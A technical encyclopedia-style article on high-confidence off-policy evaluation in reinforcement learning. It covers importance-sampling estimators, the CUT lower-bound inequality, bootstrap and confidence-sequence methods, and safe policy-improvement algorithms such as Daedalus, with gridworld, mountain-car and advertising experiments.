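# High-confidence off-policy evaluation and policy improvement

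## Estimating an untried policy from old data

High-confidence off-policy evaluation (HCOPE) is a statistical technique for judging a decision-making rule before anyone has used it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. HCOPE uses records of decisions made under older rules to compute a lower bound on the new rule's average performance, at a confidence level the user chooses. High-confidence policy improvement also searches for a better rule and returns one only if its lower bound is high enough.

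Estimates from old data are needed when a policy is already in use and a bad replacement could do serious harm. Suppose doctors treat a sometimes fatal disease by an established routine, and a learning algorithm uses past cases to propose another. A trial would show which is better, but a bad proposal would harm the patients in it. A company that selects advertisements for website visitors faces the same problem, though it risks only money. Methods for estimating a new policy's results from old records existed before 2015, but their estimates could be far off, and they gave users no measure of the possible error.

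*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) supplied that measure. All three researchers worked with Adobe Research, whose parent company sells software for targeting advertisements. Philip Thomas was also a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh was also at the French institute INRIA. Their second paper that year, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, added the search for a better rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral thesis finished that September, combined and extended the two methods.

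### The guarantee

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run of decisions from start to finish, lasting at most T steps. A trajectory is the record of an episode's situations, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, possibly with later rewards discounted, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The performance of a policy, ρ(π), is its expected return, the average over endlessly many episodes. A behavior policy, πb, is a policy that generated recorded data, and the evaluation policy, πe, is the new policy the user wants to judge. The data can come from several behavior policies, as long as the user knows which one produced each trajectory and the probabilities with which it chose actions.

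An HCOPE method takes the recorded trajectories, the evaluation policy and an error probability δ, and returns a single number, the bound. It must satisfy

Pr(ρ(πe) ≥ bound) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the bound may exceed the true performance for at most 5% of the data sets that the behavior policies could have produced. A method that always returned 0 would meet this condition but be useless, so a good method must also give bounds that are only slightly below the true performance.

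The 95% in a 95% confidence lower bound describes the procedure that computes the bound, which gives a value above the policy's true performance on at most one data set in twenty. Suppose a researcher computes a bound of 0.8 for a new policy. Thomas warns against reporting that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95. The true performance and 0.8 are both fixed numbers, so the inequality between them either holds or fails. The randomness was in the episodes that produced the data. The researcher should report only that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound.

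### Reweighting old trajectories

To compute such a bound, the method first needs an estimate of ρ(πe) from each trajectory, although every trajectory may come from a different policy. Importance sampling, a technique that reinforcement learning researchers already used by 2000, corrects for the mismatch. Write G(h) for the return of a trajectory h. The performance of the evaluation policy is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of Pr(h | πe) × G(h). Multiplying and dividing each term by the trajectory's probability under the behavior policy changes nothing:

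ρ(πe) = Σ Pr(h | πb) × [Pr(h | πe) / Pr(h | πb)] × G(h).

The right-hand side is now an average over trajectories from the behavior policy. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, and the weight times the return is the importance-weighted return. If a trajectory is three times as likely under the new policy as under the behavior policy, its return is multiplied by three to correct for its underrepresentation in the data.

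Nobody knows the probability of a whole trajectory, since it depends on how patients respond or how visitors behave. The ratio does not require it. The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors: the chance of the starting situation and then, at each step, the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probabilities for the reward and the next situation. The environment's factors are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves

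weight = product over all steps of πe(action | situation) / πb(action | situation).

The user has both sets of action probabilities and so needs no model of the environment. Thomas proves that the cancellation holds even when the policy has access to only part of the environment's state, provided its action depends only on the current observation. The average of the importance-weighted returns is then an unbiased estimate, which means that its expected value is exactly ρ(πe) for any number of trajectories.

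An importance-sampling estimate can vary widely because its weights multiply across steps. For example, if the behavior policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the evaluation policy takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. Over two steps, the four possible action sequences have weights 3.24, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04. The sequences are equally likely under the behavior policy, so the average weight is 1.

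Over 20 steps the weights still average 1, but the largest is 1.8²⁰, about 127,000, for a sequence that the behavior policy produces about once in a million episodes. A sequence with ten of each action has a weight of about 0.00004. The mean squared weight is 1.64 for one step and 1.64²⁰, about 20,000, for twenty. Even if every return were 1, the user would need about eight million episodes to reduce the standard error of the estimate to 0.05.

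### Two gridworld experiments

Thomas tested the estimator on a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves around a four-by-four board for at most 100 steps. The agent loses one point for entering most squares and ten for entering one particular square. It gains one point for entering another square and ten for reaching the far corner, which ends the episode. Under the behavior policy, the agent moved in a random direction at every step, and performance was about 0.836. Under the evaluation policy, it went fairly directly to the corner, and performance was about 0.900.

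Importance sampling on 500,000 trajectories from a random policy gave an estimate of 0.900, which matches the true value to three decimals. But about 70% of the weighted returns behind that average were close to zero, and the largest was 68.3. An estimate from only a handful of trajectories would therefore usually be far too low and occasionally far too high. The theoretical maximum weighted return was 8.9 × 10⁵⁹, assuming that the most extreme ratio of action probabilities, nearly 4, recurs at all 100 steps. Classical confidence bounds widen in proportion to that maximum, so the 2015 work needed a new bound, the CUT inequality.

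The estimator fails completely on a second pair of policies in the same gridworld. Under the behavior policy, π3 in the thesis, the agent heads for the corner. Under the evaluation policy, π4, it stops two squares short of the corner, on the square worth a point, and stays there by pushing against the edge of the board. π4 takes that action with probability 0.993, and π3 takes it with probability 0.340. About half of all episodes under π4 follow one particular trajectory, in which the agent walks to that square and remains there until time runs out. This trajectory has probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under π3, so its weight is on the order of 10⁴⁶. It alone contributes about half of the estimator's expected value of 0.97.

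No one will ever record that trajectory under π3, so in practice the estimate stays far below the truth. In Thomas's run of about four million episodes, it stayed near zero, jumped when a rare trajectory with a large weight appeared, and then decayed until the next one. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because the average includes data sets that nobody will collect. Accuracy depends on how much the policies overlap, and near-deterministic policies are not a problem in themselves. When Thomas used π4 to evaluate π5, a slightly more deterministic version of it, every estimator did well because the trajectories that mattered for π5 were common under π4.

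### Actions missing from the data

The behavior policy may never take some action that the evaluation policy would take. The formula still works because, as Thomas and colleagues note, an action of probability zero never appears in the data and so never causes a division by zero. Trajectories that contain the action are missing from the sum. Each would have added its probability under the evaluation policy times its return, and returns are never negative, so their absence can only lower the expected estimate. If an untried treatment appeared in 30% of the evaluation policy's episodes, and those episodes had an average return of 0.9, the estimate would be 0.27 too low on average. A lower bound would become looser but remain valid.

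### Per-decision and weighted estimators

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole return by the weight of the whole trajectory. This unnecessarily weights early rewards by the ratios for later actions, which cannot affect them. Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. On the same 500,000 gridworld trajectories, PDIS estimates ranged from 0.800 to 1.601, compared with near 0 to 68.3 for the ordinary estimator. However, PDIS can also multiply negative rewards by enormous weights, so its smallest possible value here is about −10⁵⁸. The lower bounds in the thesis work badly when an estimator's smallest possible value is far below the true performance.

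Thomas therefore introduced a normalized version (NPDIS), which subtracts the smallest possible reward from every reward before weighting, then adds back the total subtracted. This restores the lower bound of zero, and therefore the guarantee that missing actions only lower the expected estimate. However, normalizing loses most of the gain. The largest value in the gridworld rose to 60.5, and the mean squared error averaged 72% of the ordinary estimator's.

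Weighted importance sampling (WIS) adds up the weighted returns as the ordinary estimator does, but divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. The result always lies between 0 and 1, however large any single weight is. Thomas's consistent weighted per-decision estimator (CWPDIS) does the same separately for the rewards at each step. It is called "consistent" because it corrects an earlier weighted per-decision estimator, which can converge to the wrong value even when the old and new policies are identical.

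| Estimator | Weight on each reward | Divisor | Unbiased? | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all steps | number of trajectories | yes | 0 to very large |
| PDIS | steps so far | number of trajectories | yes | very negative to very large |
| NPDIS | steps so far, rewards shifted to be nonnegative | number of trajectories | yes | 0 to very large |
| WIS | all steps | sum of the weights | no | 0 to 1 |
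| CWPDIS | steps so far | sum of the weights at that step | no | 0 to 1 |

The weighted estimators are biased toward the performance of the behavior policy. With a single trajectory, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the estimate is that trajectory's return, whose expected value is the behavior policy's performance. As data accumulate, the estimate moves toward the performance of the evaluation policy. In the π3-to-π4 case, it began near 0.90, the performance of π3, and after about four million episodes had moved little toward π4's 0.97. When the evaluation policy is worse than the behavior policy, this bias makes it look better than it is.

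If the old policy never takes some of the new policy's actions, a weighted estimator can remain wrong no matter how much data is collected. In Thomas's counterexample, the new policy produces outcomes worth 0 and 1 equally often, while the old policy produces only the outcome worth 1. The true value of the new policy is 0.5, but every sample has the same weight, so the weights cancel and the estimate is 1 at any sample size.

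The choice between the families depends on the purpose. On most of Thomas's policy pairs, the weighted estimators had errors several orders of magnitude below those of ordinary importance sampling and NPDIS. But an exact HCOPE method must keep its error rate at or below δ without further assumptions. This requires an unbiased estimate from each trajectory, so Thomas uses NPDIS. He uses CWPDIS for the approximate methods, which add an assumption and only aim at an error rate near δ.

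### Adding a model of the environment

Another way to tame the weights is to give them less to multiply. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model, fitted to part of the data, that predicts the reward to come after each action. For a single step their estimate is

predicted value of the situation under πe + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward).

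For longer episodes, the formula is applied backwards from the last step. If the model is accurate, the difference in parentheses is small, so a large weight has little effect on the estimate. The weighted differences correct the model's error on average, so the estimate is unbiased even when the model is bad, as long as the behavior probabilities are right and the model is fitted to separate data.

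In the 20-step case above, with a fixed reward for each action, a perfect model would remove the variance. If the rewards also contain random noise, weights of up to 127,000 multiply that noise, and some variance remains even with a perfect model. Jiang and Li prove that in the hardest setting, where the analyst assumes nothing about which histories lead to the same state, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than theirs has with a perfect model.

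Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted some bias to reduce the error further. Their weighted doubly robust estimator divides by the sum of the weights, as WIS does, and it too starts from the behavior policy's performance. In their simulations it beat every other estimator that used importance weights on all steps, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The model's prediction alone was more accurate when the model quickly converged to the true environment, but when the model could not represent the environment, its error stopped shrinking even with more data.

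Their second estimator, MAGIC, uses importance weights for the first few steps and the model for the rest. It does this for several switching points and mixes the results to minimize the estimated mean squared error. In most tests, MAGIC did about as well as the better of the two methods it combines, or beat it. It gives a good single estimate, but its bias rules it out for the exact guarantee.

### Long horizons

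The number of steps, or horizon, remains the main obstacle. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave the exponential growth of variance with the horizon its usual name and proposed a way around it. In the paper's example, states form a ring, and the old policy tends to step clockwise while the new one, with the same probability, steps counterclockwise. Whole-trajectory weights explode, although in the long run both policies visit every state equally often. It is enough to weight each reward by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, times the ratio of how often the new and old policies visit the state. This second ratio is 1 on the ring, but in other problems the analyst has to estimate it from data.

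Shorter products of importance ratios do not always reduce variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, gave a two-step problem in which ordinary importance sampling has a variance of 0.23, the per-decision estimator 0.27 and the state-visit estimator 0.32, even with exact visit ratios. The weighted rewards at different steps are correlated, and changing the weights can change those correlations in ways that increase the variance. For long horizons, they found conditions under which the variance of the per-decision and state-visit estimators grows only with the square of the horizon, while that of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially.

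Little had changed by 2025. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that the number of trajectories sufficient for a given accuracy grows like Cᵀ, where C is the largest single-step ratio, and that weighted and doubly robust versions generally behave similarly. It gives an example with one state and two actions, much like the 20-step case. A moderate amount of data is enough to learn what each action yields, but the variance of importance sampling is still exponential.

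The Markov property makes the problem easier, meaning that the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next. Methods that use this property fit a function that estimates the expected future reward from each state and action. They need data only on those pairs, whereas importance sampling needs data on whole trajectories. However, their estimates depend on the Markov property and on the quality of the fitted function, whose bias is hard to quantify from data, as Jiang and Li objected. A confidence bound built on such an estimate therefore needs assumptions that plain importance sampling does not.

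In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance grows from 2.8 at 4 steps to 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 × 10⁹ at 64. The true variance is higher at 64 steps than at 32, but an estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 because the trajectories responsible for the variance were too rare to appear. A small observed spread in the weights is therefore not evidence that the estimate is sound. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the calculated variance was often too large for the computer to represent.

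When episodes are long enough, the problem remains even if the policies are similar. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports tests on simulated robots with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The per-decision and doubly robust estimators gave unreliable values even though nine in ten of the recorded actions came from the policy being evaluated.

Efficient methods exist for systems in which the analyst observes every relevant state, according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026). Without full observation, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, still tends to grow exponentially. The paper belongs to a line of work that considers only policies close to the one in use, which keeps each step's ratio near 1. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses state-visit weighting to estimate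 how an AI agent will perform from trajectories generated by other policies, and notes that the estimate becomes imprecise when the agent often enters situations that are rare in the recorded data.

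## Turning weighted returns into a lower bound

Thomas and colleagues get a lower bound by subtracting a margin from the average of the importance-weighted returns. The margin comes from a concentration inequality, a theorem that bounds how much the average of n independent samples is likely to differ from their true mean. Here the samples X₁, …, Xₙ are the weighted returns of n trajectories. Their true mean is ρ(πe), or less if the data lack some of the new policy's actions.

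### Why the standard inequalities fail

The best-known concentration inequality is Chernoff-Hoeffding. If every sample must lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ average(X) − b √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The margin is proportional to b, the largest value a sample could take, even if no recorded sample comes near it. Thomas and colleagues illustrated this with mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They limited episodes to 20 steps and recorded 100,000 trajectories from a suboptimal policy. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but b was about 1.5 billion. (The paper gives b as 10⁹·⁴, or 2.5 billion, but its results imply the smaller figure.) Chernoff-Hoeffding would need more than 10²¹ trajectories for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence.

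The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, also uses the sample variance V:

true mean ≥ average(X) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n).

The term containing b now shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but on mountain car that term alone would still take about 260 billion trajectories to fall to 0.05.

Anderson's inequality (1969) does not depend on b. In effect, it replaces the largest samples with zeros before averaging. The fraction it replaces is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), which for 100,000 samples at 95% confidence is 0.43%, or about 430 samples. This works badly when a few large weighted returns make up most of the average. On mountain car it lowered the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so those 430 trajectories had made up about 70% of the estimate. The inequality also requires samples from a single distribution, so it cannot be used with data from several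 behavior policies.

### Capping the large values

A lower bound can safely understate large values. The 2015 inequality uses this fact in four steps:

1. Choose a threshold c and replace each weighted return X with Y = min(X, c). Y is never larger than X, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on ρ(πe).
2. Divide each Y by c, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
3. Apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to these rescaled values, with b = 1.
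4. Multiply the resulting bound by c to undo the rescaling.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

ρ(πe) ≥ average(Y) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n),

where V is now the sample variance of Y. The user's threshold c has taken the place of b, so nobody needs to work out the largest possible weight. In the thesis, Thomas named this the CUT inequality, for "collapsed upper tail".

Dividing each capped value by its threshold c puts all the values on the same range. This matters when the data come from several behavior policies, because some may produce much larger importance weights than others and need their own thresholds. With a single threshold, the rescaling does not change the result. The general theorem averages the capped values with weights proportional to 1/c, so trajectories with lower thresholds count for more.

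### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold c preserves more of the average but widens the margin. The term in c is proportional to c/n, so larger data sets allow higher thresholds. On mountain car, the best threshold was around 100, which makes this term about 0.009. When c equals b, nothing is capped and the inequality reduces to empirical Bernstein.

The theorem holds only if c is fixed independently of the data used to compute the bound. If a user tried many thresholds on the same data and kept the highest bound, that bound might be high by chance, and the error rate could exceed δ. The proof relies on the empirical Bernstein inequality, which requires the capped values to be independent, and computing the threshold from the samples would make them depend on one another.

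Thomas and colleagues therefore split the data. They use the smaller part to predict the bound that the larger part will give for each threshold c, combining the average and variance of the smaller part with the sample size of the larger part. They pick the threshold with the highest predicted bound, subject to a minimum c of 1, and compute the actual bound from the larger part alone. The paper set aside one-twentieth of the data for choosing c. The thesis set aside one-fifth, on the reasoning that this wastes at most 20% of it. Both works call the scheme ad hoc.

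Bottou and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, had independently developed a similar method while studying advertising on the Bing search engine. They set every importance weight above a threshold to zero, using the fifth-largest weight in the same data as the threshold. They acknowledge in a footnote that the theory requires choosing the threshold before seeing the data, so the error rate is only approximately δ. Discarding also loses more than capping does. With a threshold of 100, a value of 150 counts as 100 after capping but as zero after discarding.

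In every gridworld test in the thesis, CUT gave a higher lower bound than this method, even when both used ordinary importance sampling. Thomas could not tell whether the choice of threshold or the capping caused the difference.

Unlike a single lower bound, the Bing method gives a two-sided interval and separates uncertainty due to a small sample from uncertainty due to situations that the old policy rarely explored. If the second kind dominates, more data from the same policy will not help much, and the user should change how the data are collected. Bottou and colleagues tested their estimates on 22 million search pages on which Bing had randomly varied the settings that decide which advertisements appear prominently. Their predictions for settings about 18% lower closely matched measurements from separate traffic.

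### Results on mountain car and advertising

These are the 95% lower bounds from the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories, whose average weighted return was 0.191:

| Inequality | Range term in the margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| CUT | proportional to c/n | 0.154 |
| Anderson | none | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | proportional to b/n | −129,703 |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | proportional to b/√n | −5,831,000 |

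Performance cannot be negative, so the last two bounds are useless. The CUT bound is 0.037 below the average. The range term accounts for about 0.009 of this gap, and most of the rest comes from the variance term and capping.

The advertising study was closer to a real application, although it ran in a simulator. Adobe had fitted the simulator to records from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of 20 steps, the policy used 31 numbers describing the visitor to choose between two classes of advertisement, and a click earned a reward of 1. Clicks were rare, averaging 0.0765 per trajectory under the behavior policy and about 0.086 under the evaluation policy, which came from a reinforcement learning algorithm.

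Two million trajectories from the behavior policy gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's performance, just above the behavior policy's own performance. Five million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. The researchers then ran the new policy in the simulator for a million episodes and computed a bound of 0.081 (printed as 0.81, evidently a misprint) from all six million trajectories. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality never gave a bound above −22.

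In the thesis, Thomas repeated the exercise with ten-step episodes and a simulator fitted to another company's data, measuring performance as the click rate per visit. The existing policy's rate was 0.00432 and the new policy's was about 0.00496. From 100,000 trajectories, a tenth of them from a policy that chose at random, CUT gave a 95% lower bound of 0.00447, which is above the existing policy's rate. The first study needed far more data to show an improvement. The shorter episodes probably helped, but Thomas had also switched to the NPDIS estimator, and the websites were different.

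### Student's t and the bootstrap

CUT is valid for any distribution of nonnegative samples, and this generality makes it loose. Thomas also tried two standard statistical methods that give tighter but only approximate bounds. The first, Student's t, assumes that the average of the samples follows a normal distribution, as it approximately does for large n. The bound is

average(X) − t × s/√n,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is about 1.64 for large samples at 95% confidence. By comparison, the variance term in CUT alone amounts to 2.72 standard errors of the capped values.

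The second method, the bootstrap, draws n trajectories with replacement from the data at random, computes the estimate from them, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 results approximates the unknown spread of the original estimate, so a simple 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of them fall below. Thomas used a version called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which adjusts for bias and skew. The bootstrap works with any estimator, including CWPDIS, which CUT cannot use.

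Thomas tested how often each method's lower bound exceeded the true mean, with a target error rate of 5%. The test used between 5 and 2,000 samples from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, and a million trials. CUT and Anderson's inequality never gave a bound above the true mean. Student's t had an error rate below 5% on small samples and close to 5% on large ones. BCa's error rate was slightly above 5% for most sample sizes. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh reported a similar test and argued that BCa is reliable enough for high-risk uses because medical researchers rely on it.

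The gamma distribution was a mild test, however. The largest of 100,000 draws from it is typically about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was about 1,650 times the mean.

The gridworld tests exposed a more serious problem. In one, Thomas used trajectories from π4, whose performance is 0.97, to bound the performance of π3, which is 0.90. With little data, BCa with CWPDIS had an error rate far above 5%, and its average lower bound was above π3's true performance. CWPDIS mostly reflects the behavior policy's performance when there is little data, and the bootstrap cannot detect this bias because every resampled data set shares it. The error rate fell as data accumulated. Even with little data, the bounds seldom exceeded the better policy's performance, so they would rarely have made π3 look like an improvement on π4. When the evaluation policy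 was the better one, the error rate stayed near 5%.

### Bootstrapping with a model

*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) reduced the data needed by adding a model of the environment. The first method it proposes fits a new model to each resampled data set and simulates the evaluation policy in that model. The second method bootstraps Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator.

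They tested both on mountain car, this time with up to 100 steps and a random behavior policy, and on a task of steering an agent around cliffs. With enough data to fit a reasonable model, both methods generally came closer to the true performance than bootstraps based on importance sampling alone. On mountain car their error rates were well below 5%, though every method could exceed 5% with only two trajectories.

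Hanna and colleagues also tried the cliff task with a type of model that could not represent the environment. The purely model-based bound settled at a value that was too low, and more data did not correct it. This error was on the safe side, but a different wrong model could push the bound above the true performance. The doubly robust version does not have this permanent bias, though with the wrong model it needed more data to outperform a plain weighted estimator.

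Hanna and colleagues also derived a limit on the model's bias, but it scales with the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the lower bound in practice. They recommend exact methods when safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data. If nobody knows the behavior policy's action probabilities, as may happen with doctors' treatment decisions, importance sampling is impossible and the model-based bootstrap may be the only option. *PERRY* (2025) continues this work with two ways to compute confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data.

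### Tighter exact bounds

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) gives an exact bound that is never looser than Anderson's and, at the usual confidence levels, never looser than Chernoff-Hoeffding. In simulations with samples between 0 and 1, it was often much tighter than both.

The new bound's improvement over Anderson's depends on knowing both ends of the range. Weighted returns have a lower end of 0, but their upper end may be in the billions, which leaves the new bound little or no better than Anderson's. Capping the returns would reduce the upper end, and the argument in step 1 would still hold because it works with any valid lower bound on the mean of Y. The data would still have to come from a single behavior policy because the proof assumes identically distributed samples.

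The 2015 bounds also require the user to fix the sample size in advance. In the advertising study, Thomas and colleagues computed a bound from two million trajectories, judged that the improvement might be too small to justify the cost of switching, and collected three million more. Each bound has an error probability of up to 5%, so the chance that at least one of the study's three bounds is wrong could be as high as 15%. A user who keeps collecting data until the bound reaches a target can exceed the allowed error rate by even more.

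A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can stop at any time. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, built such sequences from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the true mean could be as low as m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the samples will exceed m. In a simple version, each new sample X multiplies the gambler's wealth by

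1 + λ(X − m),

where the gambler picks λ, between 0 and 1/m, before seeing X. If the true mean is m or less, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The lower bound is the smallest m against which the gambler has not reached 1/δ. With m = 0.1 and λ = 2, a sample of 0 multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and a sample of 3 multiplies it by 6.8. The wealth can never become negative as long as the samples are nonnegative, so the lower bound needs neither b nor a cap.

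*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to data from a policy that changes as it learns. Its bound depends on the variance in the data rather than scaling with the maximum weight, which can be unknown or even infinite. In the paper's example, a trial gives a new drug to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most weights for treated patients are then 5 while the maximum is 1,000, so a bound that scales with the maximum would be needlessly wide.

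Both papers deal with contextual bandits, where each person receives a single decision. The simple betting game would also work with the weighted returns of whole trajectories, but it would not remove the variance that builds up over long episodes. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that large weights remain a problem even for single decisions when the old policy rarely took the actions that the new one favors.

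Other recent work replaces the hard cap with a smooth one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2024 method that shrinks large importance ratios logarithmically. Its bounds remain valid when the same data are used to select a policy, whereas the CUT inequality requires a separate test set. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with one that damps large values, and analyzes it for heavy-tailed weighted rewards.

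A bound on the average also doesn't rule out a small chance of a very bad outcome. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) therefore bounds the error in the estimated distribution of outcomes under the new policy, again for single decisions. Its bounds are computed from the data and hold even if the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions.

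## Choosing a new policy and testing it

The bounds so far apply to a given policy, but high-confidence policy improvement must also find a policy to test. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with performance below a baseline ρ− is at most δ, where the user chooses both ρ− and δ. If no policy passes the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the user keeps the old policy. They call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it uses an approximate bound, such as one from the bootstrap.

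### Why one policy gets one test

Suppose an algorithm considers two policies, both worse than the baseline, and tests each on all the data with δ = 0.05. It returns a policy if either one passes. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a bad policy, so the algorithm's error rate can reach 10%. With twenty bad policies and independent tests, it could reach 64%. A real search compares far more policies and favors those that look better in the data than they are. In preliminary experiments, Thomas chose and tested a policy on the same data, and the error rates were much too high.

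Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The 2015 algorithm avoids it by testing only one policy:

1. Put one-fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set. If it is at least ρ−, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

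The test data are not used to choose the candidate, so the error rate stays at or below δ no matter how step 2 works. A poor search only makes the algorithm return "No Solution Found" more often.

The paper's pseudocode has a small flaw in step 3. The exact method uses one-twentieth of the test set to choose the threshold c and averages the capped returns of the rest. But it calculates the margin using the size of the whole test set, which makes the term in c about 5% too small and the variance term about 2.5% too small. The version in the thesis uses only the number of remaining trajectories. The bound as printed is therefore not strictly exact, though the CUT inequality is so conservative that the flaw probably changed no results.

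### Searching for a candidate that will pass

The policy with the highest predicted performance may be a poor candidate. If it differs greatly from the old policy, its importance weights vary widely and its lower bound will be low. The search therefore gives each policy a score:

- its predicted performance, if its predicted lower bound is at least ρ−;
- its predicted lower bound, otherwise.

The predicted performance comes from weighted importance sampling. The predicted lower bound is calculated from the average and spread of the training data and the number of trajectories in the test set. Suppose the baseline is 0.5. A policy with a predicted performance of 0.8 and a predicted bound of 0.4 scores 0.4. A policy with a predicted performance of 0.6 and a predicted bound of 0.52 scores 0.6, so the search ranks it higher. Thomas and colleagues maximized the score with CMA-ES, a general-purpose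 evolutionary search method, which required a lot of computation.

With a small training set, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that looks excellent on the training data and then fails the test. To limit this, the algorithm can mix each new policy π with the initial policy π0:

mixed probability of an action = α × π(action | situation) + (1 − α) × π0(action | situation).

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixed policy must take it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small α keeps the candidate close to the initial policy but rules out large improvements.

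The algorithm sets α by cross-validation within the training set. It divides the training data into as many as 20 parts, searches for a policy using all but one part, and scores that policy on the part left out. It repeats this for each part, picks the α with the best average score, and searches again using the whole training set.

On mountain car, the exact version needed 900 trajectories to improve the policy without cross-validation and 400 with it. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, every version found an optimal policy.

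Cross-validation helped less when data were plentiful. Thomas ran further tests on a simplified gridworld, in which the reward was −1 at every step and episodes lasted at most ten steps. With 50 trajectories, only the bootstrap version with cross-validation ever changed the policy. With 700, the exact and bootstrap versions both improved it, but cross-validation slightly reduced the bootstrap version's gains, probably by keeping candidates too close to the initial policy.

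### Repeated improvement

A user can deploy the new policy, collect more data and run the algorithm again. Thomas and colleagues named this repeated version Daedalus. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the test. In each round, it runs the listed policy with the highest predicted performance, divides the new trajectories between the training and test sets, and searches for another candidate. When a new policy joins the list, Daedalus empties the test set.

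The limit δ applies to each round separately. The paper incorrectly stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy is at most 2δ, or 10% at δ = 0.05, for any number of rounds k. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to kδ, which the thesis already gave. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything about the whole run. Thomas left open whether the slightly lower limit 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ holds, since the rounds share training data and are not independent. That limit would still allow a 64% chance of accepting at least one bad policy over 20 rounds.

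One remedy is to make the test stricter each round, with an error probability of δ/2 in the first, δ/4 in the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. However, a stricter test has a wider margin. By the tenth round at δ = 0.05, the variance term of the CUT inequality would be about 1.7 times as large as in a single test at δ, so the user would need almost three times as much data to offset the increase.

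Emptying the test set wastes data, so the experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the data. The test set grows with every round, but the tests are no longer independent of the candidates. The first round's test data affect which policy collects the next batch, and that batch affects the second candidate, which Daedalus2 tests partly on the first round's data. Daedalus2 also uses test data to compare policies on its list. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be much smaller than the safety margin in the CUT inequality, but they did not prove it. With that inequality, the guarantee is exact only until the first policy change.

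Daedalus2 learned faster than the batch algorithm, which used a single large batch of data, because each better policy produced data that were more informative about still better ones. With 200 mountain-car trajectories, the t-test and bootstrap versions of the batch algorithm reached a performance of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

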